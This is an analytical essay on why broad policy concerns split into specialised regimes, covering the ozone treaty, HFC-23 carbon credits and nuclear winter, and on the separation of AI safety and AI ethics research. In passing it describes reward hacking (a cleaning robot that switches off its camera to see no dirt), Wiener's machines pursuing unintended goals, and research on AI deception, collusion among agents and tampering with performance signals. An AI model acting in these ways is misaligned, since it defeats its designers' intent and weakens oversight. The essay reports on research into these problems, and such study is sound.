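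Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research on epistemic communities has stuck to groups of scientists and single case studies. Researchers who pick one influential group at a time learn little about how often experts fail to persuade anyone. Haas's own collection includes a study of economic planning after the Second World War, in which experts got their way only on matters politicians were not fighting over. Expert networks also do not always divide a subject, as Haas and Haas count the Club of Rome itself as an epistemic community.

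Governments also influence what the experts study. In *Producing the Climate*, Allan (2016) argues that governments came to treat the climate as a geophysical system of gases and temperatures, rather than as a matter of living things, because American state agencies, especially parts of the military, steered and sped up the geophysical sciences in the 1950s. Diplomats later discussed the climate in terms drawn from those sciences. In the 1990s governments asked for studies of carbon sinks, such as forests that absorb carbon dioxide, and scientists and officials expanded "the climate" to include more gases and land use. Forests thus entered the climate negotiations as stores of carbon, while the biodiversity convention continued to cover their species.

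Military money was probably not the whole reason. Carbon dioxide warms the planet through a physical process, so physicists and meteorologists would have been central to the subject whoever paid them. Funding better explains why ecology came in late. A narrow physical definition also suited a treaty. Corry (2024), in *Making the climate malleable*, calls the climate a "weakly malleable" object of governance because the aim has been only to keep it close to its pre-industrial baseline. If governments began to alter the climate on purpose, for instance by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, they would have to decide what climate they wanted, which Corry expects to cause more conflict.

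Once an agency exists, its staff have reasons to keep its subject separate. Haas and Haas write that most bureaucrats prefer to split a complicated problem into pieces that existing units can handle with existing routines. After campaigners in the United States showed in the early 1980s that World Bank projects in Brazil were helping to destroy the Amazon rainforest, the Bank's president, Barber Conable, set up an environment department. The department had no control over the divisions that designed the loans, and they largely carried on as before. The Bank changed only after Conable placed environmental staff inside those divisions. By 1994 it had added nearly 200 environmental specialists, and since 1989 its staff had reappraised almost three-quarters of its projects for environmental damage. Pressure from the US government, the Bank's largest shareholder, also contributed to the change.

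Haas and Haas did not measure how budgets or promotions affected anyone's decisions, so the role of careers is an inference from how the two arrangements worked out. Money can also move an agency towards a new subject. After a world climate conference in 1990, the World Meteorological Organization turned from weather towards climate and other environmental work. By 1993 this work made up 30 percent of its scientific and technical budget, which gave the agency a stake in climate as a separate subject.

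Finally, negotiators look for something they can settle. Haas and Haas classify problems by how far people can break them into parts. A problem is "nondecomposable" if a solution has to account for every link, and "partially decomposable" if a solution can ignore some links and still work. Including more links describes the problem more accurately but makes it harder to negotiate, because every new subject has to go into one large package deal.

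The nuclear test ban of 1963 is a clear example of one problem getting its own treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on all tests, but instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviets offered no more than three, and the three governments instead banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This was a good solution to radioactive fallout, which could be separated from the rest of the arms race. It did little to slow weapons development, and testing continued underground for decades.

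### Whether the whole ever had supporters

Haas and Haas doubt the assumption behind all this, that there was a whole to divide. They write that there was "still no political constituency" for a vision in which everything affects everything else, and that almost nobody could say how to make policy on that basis. In their view, insisting that a problem is indivisible when no organisation can handle it whole is "the equivalent of wishing to fail". They advise the UN against combining collective security, human rights, democratisation and ethnic self-determination in a single programme, because governments disagree about the values involved and the UN would only discredit itself.

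The history of the broad approach gives them some support. The Club of Rome's *The age of stubborn hope* (2026) records that the Club set up its own specialised working groups on energy, technology and economics in the late 1970s. Slaughter and Riedy, in *Understanding and resolving the global problematique*, divide the problematique into 11 subjects, from demography to education, and observe that each has produced its own "futures of" industry, with its own scholars, university centres and publications. In 1973 the Swedish government set up a secretariat for futures studies in the prime minister's office. Haikola (2023), in *Framtidens fragmentering* ("The fragmentation of the future"), shows that its early projects assumed Swedes could shape their own future and even influence that of other countries. Later projects dealt with how particular parts of Swedish society might adjust to changes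 from abroad. After about ten years the government moved the secretariat to a research council, and it lost its connection to political planning.

The rival view is largely right about institutions. No agency for the whole problematique ever existed, so nobody could break one up, and the UN would have had separate bodies even if the Club of Rome had never met. But the Brundtland commission won much wider support for joining two subjects than the Club did for joining 49, so the Club may have lacked a constituency because it joined too many. A lack of supporters means that nobody will pay for work on the links between problems, but those links may still be harmful. People who suffer from the interaction of two problems seldom have an organisation to represent them, because most organisations formed around a single problem.

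### Conditions for division

Most of the cases come from the United States and the UN, and researchers chose many of them because an idea or an institution had succeeded. The cases suggest that a broad concern is likely to divide under the following conditions, each listed with a way to check whether it applies to AI. This explanation would be wrong or incomplete if AI safety, ethics, security and labour separated without most of these conditions, or stayed together despite them.

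- **Leaders delegate the parts to different bodies.** After the first burst of attention, legislatures and governments send loss of control, discrimination, cyberattacks and jobs to different committees or ministries and rarely discuss them together again.
- **Experts on each part disagree about more than facts.** Researchers in the different communities hold different values, explain harm differently, accept different kinds of evidence and want different policies.
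- **Funders with their own purposes pay for the research that defines a part.** A military, a company or a large donor supports work on one AI problem, and its interests show in what researchers measure and what they leave out.
- **Jobs and budgets depend on one part.** Organisations hire and promote people for work on a single AI problem, and joint projects have no budget or sit in a department without influence.
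- **Negotiators can settle one part without the others.** A law or treaty on one AI problem can pass because it leaves out the subjects on which the parties disagree.
- **Nobody with power over the specialists wants the parts joined.** No government, funder or campaign that the separate bodies depend on makes them work together, as outside pressure did at the World Bank.

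## What specialisation gained and what it lost

The treaty that protects the ozone layer is the usual example of success in tackling one environmental problem at a time. Its history also includes an expensive failure, because some chemicals that were safe for ozone were bad for the climate, which had a treaty of its own. Specialisation failed in a different way with nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war. Arms negotiators dealt with the cause, but the climate scientists and agronomists whose expertise covered the effects had no part in the negotiations.

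### Why the ozone treaty worked

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, are stable enough to reach the ozone layer intact. Sunlight there breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

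Ozone depletion suited a narrow treaty. A few chemical companies, led by DuPont in the United States, made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could control the chemicals at the factory instead of supervising millions of refrigerator owners. The same companies could make substitutes, and once they expected restrictions at home, they wanted their foreign competitors to face them too. Treaty members also agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out.

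The OECD countries had negotiated the protocol quickly among themselves, but developing countries were harder to bring in. Biermann and colleagues note that after two years only ten developing countries had ratified it. Of the 13 where CFC use seemed to be rising fastest, only Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela had joined. China and India agreed to ratify only after governments changed the terms. The most important change, in 1990, was a Multilateral Fund through which industrialised countries pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals.

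The treaty also has its own expert panels, which separately assess the ozone layer, the effects of ultraviolet light and the available technology. The technology panel includes engineers from the industries concerned, who can tell governments when a use of CFCs has a workable replacement. Governments can then speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list without ratifying a new agreement. The treaty benefited from having its own money, institutions and experts, which critics of policy silos complain about in other policy communities.

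By the early 2020s countries had phased out almost 99 percent of the substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol, according to The Week's *What healing of the ozone layer means for climate crisis*. If current policies continue, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. A single year is poor evidence of the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, WMO (2026) found, while the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) attributes the greater loss in 2026 to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

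The treaty also slowed global warming, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases. Its 2022 scientific assessment estimated that the treaty would prevent 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with a world in which CFC use had kept growing. Negotiators achieved this without having to agree on anything about coal or oil.

The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, because governments assumed that little would escape. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that these emissions are larger than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research finding that, together with space debris, they could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

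### Credits for destroying a waste gas

The ozone treaty pushed manufacturers from CFCs towards hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which do less damage to ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost none. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol's emission limits covered them, so for years the ozone treaty encouraged the use of chemicals whose emissions the Protocol was meant to limit.

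The worst trouble came from HFC-23, which few companies make on purpose. It is a by-product of HCFC-22, a refrigerant and an ingredient of Teflon. The ozone treaty covered HCFC-22, and the climate treaty covered the waste. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, a factory in a developing country could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the air. It could then sell the credit to a buyer in an industrialised country that had an emissions limit to meet. Around 2007 the sums for one kilogram of HCFC-22 looked like this:

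- Making it produced about 0.03 kg of HFC-23.
- The rules counted HFC-23 as 11,700 times as harmful as carbon dioxide, so destroying 0.03 kg counted as 351 kg of carbon dioxide, or 0.351 credits.
- At €10 a credit, the factory received €3.51.
- Destroying the gas cost about €0.09, and the HCFC-22 itself sold for about €1.60.

A factory could therefore earn more than twice as much from destroying its waste as from selling its product. Nineteen factories joined, nearly the whole industry in developing countries. Together they expected about 82 million credits a year, worth €820 million at that price. Paying directly to buy and run the equipment would have cost about $31 million a year.

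The mechanism's board knew of the danger, so it accepted only factories that had already been running for several years and gave no credit for HFC-23 above 3 percent of HCFC-22 output. DuPont had kept that figure as low as 1.3 percent at its American plant. The 19 factories reported an average of 2.99 percent, and most applied after the board had set the limit. Their HCFC-22 output grew by 50 percent between 2002 and 2004, while analysts had predicted 33 percent. Output in those years helped determine how many credits they could claim. The factories may have been meeting demand for refrigerants, so these figures are suggestive at most.

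Later evidence is stronger. *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on a 2011 study by the carbon-market specialist Lambert Schneider, concludes that the safeguards failed and that the credits appear to have encouraged factories to make more HFC-23. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined Russian plants in a sister scheme. Three large projects dropped the safeguards from their documents in 2011 and raised production of waste gas to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. The timing makes ordinary demand a much less likely explanation for the increase.

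The credits reduced emissions for a while. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) calculated the world's emissions from air measurements at five remote stations. Emissions fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, partly because of the credits and partly because of cuts in industrialised countries. As the credits ended, emissions rose again, to 14,500 tonnes in 2014, probably because some factories switched off their equipment and some new factories never had any.

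In 2016 governments agreed to bring HFCs into the ozone treaty through the Kigali Amendment. Industrialised countries must cut their HFC consumption by 85 percent by 2036, and developing countries by 80 to 85 percent by 2047. Since 2020 countries that have ratified the amendment have had to destroy HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, as far as practicable. The same treaty now covers both gases, and destroying HFC-23 is a duty instead of a source of profit. By September 2025, 164 parties had ratified the amendment, and the 2022 assessment estimated that it would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

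The amendment fits a 2012 argument by the political scientists Tana Johnson and Johannes Urpelainen that governments integrate two sets of rules mainly when they fear that one will damage the other, and seldom to gain shared benefits. Biermann, van Driel and colleagues caution in *Governance Fragmentation* that Johnson and Urpelainen chose their cases by how integrated the rules already were, which makes it hard to establish causes.

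The Kigali Amendment has repaired only part of the damage. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) reports that emissions peaked at 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and were still about 14,000 in 2023. For 2021, governments reported a total of 2,800 tonnes, but air measurements implied 15,500. Other known sources could account for at most 1,800 tonnes of the difference. Either factories destroy much less HFC-23 than they report, or scientists are missing a large source. Eastern China accounts for about a third of the gap, and the monitoring network has too few stations to check what Russia and India report.

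### Nuclear winter

HFC-23 fell between two treaties that both dealt with the atmosphere, whereas the climatic effects of nuclear war fell between fields that had much less to do with each other. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires after a nuclear war could fill the air with enough smoke to block sunlight. A year later a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that land temperatures could drop below freezing even in summer. Other modellers soon found milder cooling, which some called "nuclear autumn".

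Estimating the resulting famine requires knowledge from several professions. Military planners know which targets the weapons would hit. Fire scientists can estimate how much of a city would burn and how high the soot would rise. The height matters because rain soon washes out soot that stays low. Climate modellers calculate how far temperature, rainfall and sunlight would fall. Crop scientists then estimate the harvests, and economists can judge whether countries would keep selling food to one another.

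Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the most prominent recent estimate in *Nature Food* in 2022. They modelled wars that sent 5 million to 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the smallest, between India and Pakistan, global production of food calories fell by about 7 percent within five years. In the largest, between the United States and Russia, it fell by about 90 percent. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a larger war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

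Xia and colleagues based these figures on the strong assumptions that international food trade would stop and that farmers would not switch to crops that tolerate cold. Both assumptions raise the estimated death toll, but the estimate also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase it further.

The main dispute is about the soot. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from a 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan. They found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and concluded that severe global cooling was unlikely. Robock and colleagues replied that the simulation used a suburban area with too little to burn. If Los Alamos is right, the famine estimate for such a war is far too high, even if the crop models are good. The finding would not settle the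 question for a much larger war over dense cities.

Governments did little to resolve such disputes together. The United Nations made its last broad study of the subject in 1988. The call for a new one came from the disarmament field, when scientific advisers to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons recommended it in 2023. They wanted to know how physical, environmental and social effects might interact to produce "cascading humanitarian consequences", according to Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025). The General Assembly adopted Ireland and New Zealand's resolution for a new study in December 2024, with 144 countries in favour, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* records that France, Russia and the United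 Kingdom voted against. China voted in favour, and most of the other nuclear-armed states abstained.

*Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a panel of 21 experts who are to examine the effects of nuclear war on climate, health, farming, ecosystems and economies, from the first days to decades later. The panel held a public consultation in New York in April 2026, and UNODA's *Session Program* (2026) lists a meeting in Geneva in September. The panel's report is due in 2027.

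The panel includes most of the professions needed to answer the question, but none of its seven research areas is military planning, so it will have to get its assumptions about targets from elsewhere. It also has to persuade governments that did not want the study, and a remark by its deputy chair, Tomonaga, may not help. The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* quotes his hope of showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", a claim that goes beyond the highest estimate by Xia and colleagues.

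It is hard to say how much harm the long separation did. Arms negotiators could do their work without knowing anything about harvests, but a country without nuclear weapons, far from any target, needs to know whether a nuclear war could starve its people. The answer affects how much food it should store and how hard it should press the nuclear powers.

### Speed, ambition, participation and equity

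Two cases cannot show whether dividing a subject generally does good or harm. Biermann and colleagues grouped the arguments on both sides under four headings, mostly with climate in mind, in the 2009 paper that distinguished synergistic, cooperative and conflictive fragmentation.

Supporters of smaller agreements expect them to be faster, since a few important countries can reach a deal without waiting for everyone. Countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol on ozone quickly, but then had to revise it to bring in China and India. Biermann and colleagues take this as a warning for climate agreements, because developing countries contributed little to ozone loss at the time but a great deal to climate change. Yet the quick start worked for ozone, and the early members could improve an existing treaty while they bargained with the rest.

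The choice is between an ambitious agreement among a few countries and a less ambitious one among many. A small group can promise more and try out new policies, which others may copy. But it pays more for the same total cut in emissions, because each further cut tends to cost more than the last. If a country's cost is the square of the amount it cuts, two countries cutting 10 units each pay 100 apiece, or 200 together, while one country cutting all 20 pays 400. In economic models of climate policy, more fragmented arrangements also made it costlier to hold greenhouse gases at a low level. Biermann and colleagues discuss the fear that countries will compete by weakening their standards, but they found only limited evidence of this.

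Separate regimes can bring in participants and industries that a universal treaty leaves out. The European Union included aviation in its emissions trading scheme when the Kyoto Protocol did not yet require cuts from airlines. But companies and governments can then choose the regime with the weakest obligations.

Equity is a clearer argument for large forums. Separate agreements can suit local conditions, but they give powerful countries more control over the terms. Small countries bargain better in large meetings, where they can act as a bloc. Several climate partnerships of the 2000s included major developing economies but left out the poorest countries, many of which had the most to lose from a warmer climate. Biermann and colleagues concluded that cooperative fragmentation had both benefits and drawbacks, and they found no convincing case for conflictive fragmentation.

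A decade of further research did not settle the question. The later review by Biermann and colleagues started with 6,831 social science articles on fragmentation from 2009 to 2018, of which 242 dealt with global or transnational governance. It found the literature still "fundamentally divided" over the benefits and harms, partly because researchers had studied fields that were fragmented to different degrees. Most of the studies were qualitative, climate was by far the most common subject, and very few compared one field with another. Only a handful examined the boundary between different problems, where the HFC-23 problem arose. The research is therefore more informative about how climate institutions interact than about what happens when separate communities handle problems that affect each other.

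After the financial crisis of 2008, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank could not agree on far-reaching reform, so the large economies used the Group of 20 to draw up plans. The group had no permanent staff and no enforcement power. It passed its plans back to the older institutions, where all countries had a say, and the plans usually ended as weaker compromises. A fast agreement among a few countries may therefore only postpone the slower negotiation among all of them. Other studies found that poor countries with few officials struggled to meet the many obligations that separate agreements placed on them.

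### The case for loose links

Robert Keohane and David Victor made the best-known defence of a divided system in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). A regime complex is a set of linked, fairly narrow institutions that deal with parts of the same subject, with none of them in overall charge. The climate regime complex includes the UN convention, clubs of large emitters, development banks and the ozone treaty.

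Keohane and Victor argued that a single comprehensive climate treaty is likely to be either weak or out of reach. Governments differ in how much they will pay to limit warming, none can be sure that the others will keep their promises, and it is hard to trade a concession on forests for one on, say, power stations. In a regime complex, a set of loosely linked institutions, each can go as far as its own members allow, and governments can change one without reopening the rest. Keohane and Victor accepted that some regime complexes would be inadequate, and proposed judging them by tests that include coherence, accountability and fairness.

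HFCs provide evidence both for and against loosely linked systems of governance. The Kigali Amendment supports them, because governments used a treaty that already had money, experts and a working relationship with the chemical industry, and did not have to agree on a new plan for every greenhouse gas. But a loosely linked system also produced the HFC-23 credits. Later work on such systems, covered in the review by Biermann and colleagues, therefore puts more weight on strong connections between the parts.

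### When separation helps and when it harms

Handling a problem separately works best when its remedy is known and has little effect on other problems. Replacing CFCs met the first condition almost perfectly and the second less well. But the side effect on the climate was at first a large benefit, and the harm from HFCs grew slowly enough for governments to deal with it later. The partial test ban of 1963 was similar. In both cases, insisting on solving related problems together would have delayed a good remedy for one of them.

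Separating policy fields does harm when one institution can pay for or require something whose consequences another has to handle. In these cases, who has a reason to examine the connection between the fields matters more than how large that connection is. In the carbon market, buyers wanted cheap credits and factories wanted to sell them, so neither had a reason to ask how much HCFC-22 the world needed.

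The time available for correcting a mistake also matters. The HFC-23 problem showed up in factory records and in the air, and governments changed the rules within about ten years of the first credits, though the changes had not yet taken full effect. A nuclear war would leave no time for correction, so governments have to study its effects on food and climate beforehand, even though the daily work of running an arms treaty or a food agency doesn't require that research.

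## How AI safety and AI ethics became separate research communities

In the 1970s, modellers and diplomats divided up problems that the Club of Rome had just described as a whole. Concern about AI had no comparable founding statement. The closest is the work of Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things.

### Wiener on jobs and control

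Wiener had worked on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War and concluded that automatic control would soon reach factories. After a company asked him for advice on automating human labour, he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the American car workers' union, in August 1949, in a letter reprinted as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*. Portside, a left-wing American news site, quotes his guess that a critical situation would arise within ten to twenty years, and that a war could bring "large scale industrial unemployment within two years". In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener also expected demand for purely repetitive factory work to end abruptly and permanently. His timing was wrong, as US unemployment averaged about 3.5 percent in 1969, twenty years after the letter.

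*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discusses machines that pursue the wrong goal. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, quotes two of his examples. In one, a machine plays war games under rules for victory that differ from what the country wants, so it may win on points and sacrifice everything else, even national survival. The other is the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it.

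Both worries were about machines that correct their own course. Such a machine can take over work that used to need a person's judgement, and it can also steer steadily towards a goal that nobody wanted. But no lasting research community formed around the two worries together, and later writers have mostly picked out the part that interests them. The LessWrong post compares Wiener's warnings with the forum's own discussions of AI risk. Portside recalls his letter to the union. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, presents him as an early thinker about the social and ethical effects of computers.

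### Separate beginnings

AI safety and AI ethics took shape about half a century after Wiener's article, from different starting points. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked how people could keep control of machines far more intelligent than themselves. In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that question into five problems for engineers. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its camera so that it sees no dirt. Another was how to supervise a system when people don't have time to check all its work. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, supplied a moral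 argument for putting the prevention of extinction first.

AI ethics grew out of research on systems already in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites studies of face-analysis software that made more errors on darker-skinned women, and of a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. The field drew on statistical fairness research, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape their technologies. Safety researchers often blame a failure on a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers are more likely to blame the social conditions in which people built and used the system.

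Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, identify two deeper disagreements. Most people in the safety community think developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, whereas most people in the ethics community consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The communities also tend to hold different values, with safety researchers mainly wanting to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, and ethics researchers giving priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Bristow and colleagues based these descriptions on their reading of the debate, not on a survey, and they warn that many individuals fit neither.

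The origins of AI safety are disputed. Silva and Oduro, following Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, connect the field to eugenics through overlapping movements that include transhumanism and effective altruism. Bristow and colleagues report the objection that this account lumps together distinct ideas, and add that a field with objectionable origins can still develop in a valuable direction. A field's origins are also poor evidence about whether a risk is real. Wiener's engineering work had led him to worry about controlling machines decades before most of these movements existed.

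The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on catastrophic risks, made the best-known early attempt to list the concerns together. In January 2017 it held a conference at Asilomar in California, where participants endorsed 23 principles under three headings: research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. The principles on ethics and values covered privacy, explanations for automated court decisions, shared prosperity, and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The longer-term ones included strict control of self-improving systems. The list touched on all four of today's concerns, but none of the principles mentions discrimination, which was becoming the main subject of AI ethics research. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported, which favoured general statements over hard questions about priorities.

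The Asilomar principles resemble the Club of Rome's list of 49 problems, but they lack Özbekhan's theory of how the problems interacted. For example, they include no account of how an arms race might affect privacy or jobs. The year after Asilomar, ethics researchers started the two conferences that became their field's main venues.

The separation became a public quarrel in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers on the risks of AI objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harm the industry was already doing. Roytburg and Miller nevertheless cite the broad support for a pause as common ground between the two communities.

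Researchers concerned about AI therefore formed separate groups first, and most of the calls to join them came later. This history differs from that of the problematique more in ideas than in institutions, since the United Nations also had separate agencies long before 1970. Safety and ethics researchers had separated before legislatures paid much attention to either group, so delegation by governments cannot have caused the original split. Differences in training and values are a better explanation.

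### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far apart the two communities are. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics, fairness or security. They narrowed these to 11,831 using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a test on papers labelled by hand, the keywords caught 91 percent of safety papers and 80 percent of ethics papers, but also let through about half of the unrelated ones. The researchers then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of the remaining papers, which left 6,442. The model's decisions agreed closely with those of two human checkers.

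Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to classify each paper. Papers with only safety keywords counted as pure safety (44.6 percent), those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics (45.9 percent), and all others as mixed (9.5 percent). They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that person's papers combined. Their network included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, because the rest provided too little information.

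The study linked every two authors who had written a paper together and found that 83.1 percent of these links joined people from the same camp. Among safety authors, 73.5 percent of links were to other safety authors, and among ethics authors, 68.2 percent were to other ethics authors. Based on these figures, only about 51 percent of links would have been within one camp if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp.

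But 51 percent of the authors in the network were mixed, and it is not obvious how this calculation counted them. For every 100 links between the camps, the two percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. Those 491 links are 83.1 percent of the total of 591, which leaves no room for a separate group of links to mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller cannot simply have dropped the mixed authors either. If one person has written only pure safety papers and another only pure ethics papers, they cannot have written a paper together, because it would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. The links between camps must therefore involve people who have worked on both subjects, and Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned them to whichever camp was closer.

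The 83.1 percent figure may overstate the separation, because two people who write a paper together both take part of their label from it. Co-authors will therefore tend to have similar labels even if they choose each other at random. Roytburg and Miller tested the result by shuffling the labels among the authors, but this does not remove the problem, because shuffling also breaks the link between an author's label and papers. The figure may also understate the separation, because the mixed group is probably too large. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", so a paper on gender bias that mentions validation could count as mixed.

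Roytburg and Miller also counted steps through the network, which shows whether a researcher in one camp could reach someone in the other through a chain of co-authors. Co-authors are one step apart, and a co-author's other co-authors are two steps away. The table gives the percentage of pairs within reach.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
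| 5 | 23.6 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| 7 | 40.0 | 29.5 | 33.8 |

Roytburg and Miller stress the 16.9 percent figure at five steps because it is below the 21.5 percent that shuffled labels gave. But at five steps, an ethics author could reach a larger share of the safety authors than of the other ethics authors. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from the loose ties among ethics researchers, who work in smaller or more scattered groups. The 21.5 percent may also be too high for a fair comparison. The average over all pairs of purely safety or ethics authors is about 18.6 percent, so the 21.5 percent probably includes mixed authors, who are easier to reach. The clearest sign of separation is at three steps, where pairs from different camps were less likely to connect than pairs within either camp. By seven steps, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

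The claim that a few people hold the two fields together is weaker. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors and found that 58.0 percent ran through the 1 percent of authors with the most co-authors. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Most of the concentration would therefore appear however the authors were divided, because a few senior researchers have very many co-authors. Roytburg and Miller call the connection extremely fragile because the share of paths through the top 1 percent fell to zero after they removed the 100 best-connected people. But it also fell to zero in the network with shuffled labels, and in another that kept each author's number of co-authors but changed who those co-authors were.

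Roytburg and Miller's study provides moderate evidence that close collaborators tend to come from the same camp. They pooled six years of data and did not report whether the separation was growing or shrinking. They also left out journals and preprints, and much safety research appears only as preprints or blog posts.

### What the two communities write about

Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, with a narrower definition of safety that leaves out most work on ordinary reliability. Safety grew from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. Ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent, and safety overtook it in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. General conferences on machine learning and language processing published 97 percent of the safety papers and 66 percent of the ethics papers. The two communities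 therefore publish mostly at the same general conferences, although only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at ethics conferences.

Safety and ethics papers rely on different evidence. About 94 percent of safety papers used automated scores, compared with 69 percent of ethics papers. Studies of people appeared in 1 percent of safety papers and 11 percent of ethics papers, and audits appeared in 0.4 percent of safety papers and 5 percent of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro also report that only 11 percent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. That gap is partly due to their definition of harm, which did not count abstracts that mentioned only catastrophic risk. Even so, only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or the control of untrustworthy systems. Such work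 may be more common in preprints and company reports, which they did not examine.

Their study includes one case in which the boundary between the fields matters directly. Several papers found that toxic-language filters, and training meant to make models behave well, can harm minorities, especially speakers of African American English. Safety researchers develop such tools to prevent harm, but the papers described this side effect as an ethics problem, so safety researchers who read only their own literature could easily miss it.

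Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the subjects that the two fields study. They gathered 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The ethics papers came from the two main ethics conferences, both founded in 2018. Safety has no equivalent peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended an earlier collection of safety papers with work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. They drew up 60 kinds of risk from the ethics literature and 56 from the safety literature, and assigned each paper up to three kinds.

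Some risks appeared almost entirely in one field. Only ethics researchers paid much attention to the algorithmic management of workers, the lack of any way to appeal automated decisions, unequal environmental damage, and the collection of data without consent. Almost only safety researchers studied self-improving systems, secret cooperation among AI agents, and tampering with the signals used to measure a system's performance. The fields also differed in their remedies. Ethics researchers often involved the people affected in designing a system. Safety researchers rarely did this, and instead monitored the written reasoning of models for signs of trouble.

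Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven kinds of risk that both fields studied:

- AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain
- mistaken assumptions about what a system needs to do or is able to do
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- systems that perform worse when conditions change
- deliberate misuse

The two fields usually studied these risks for different reasons. An ethics researcher might want an explanation so that someone refused a loan can challenge the decision, while a safety researcher wants to catch a dangerous system before it acts. A method that serves one purpose may be useless for the other. For example, a diagram of a model's internal circuits would not help the loan applicant challenge the refusal.

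The broad pattern is more reliable than any single entry. One of the two authors coded all the risks from titles and abstracts, in random order. No second person coded them, so it is unclear how often another coder would have chosen differently, and abstracts leave out much of what a paper discusses. The choice of conferences probably also exaggerated the contrast. Silva and Oduro found most ethics papers at general technical conferences, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not sample for their ethics half. A risk "found only in safety" may therefore appear in ethics papers published elsewhere.

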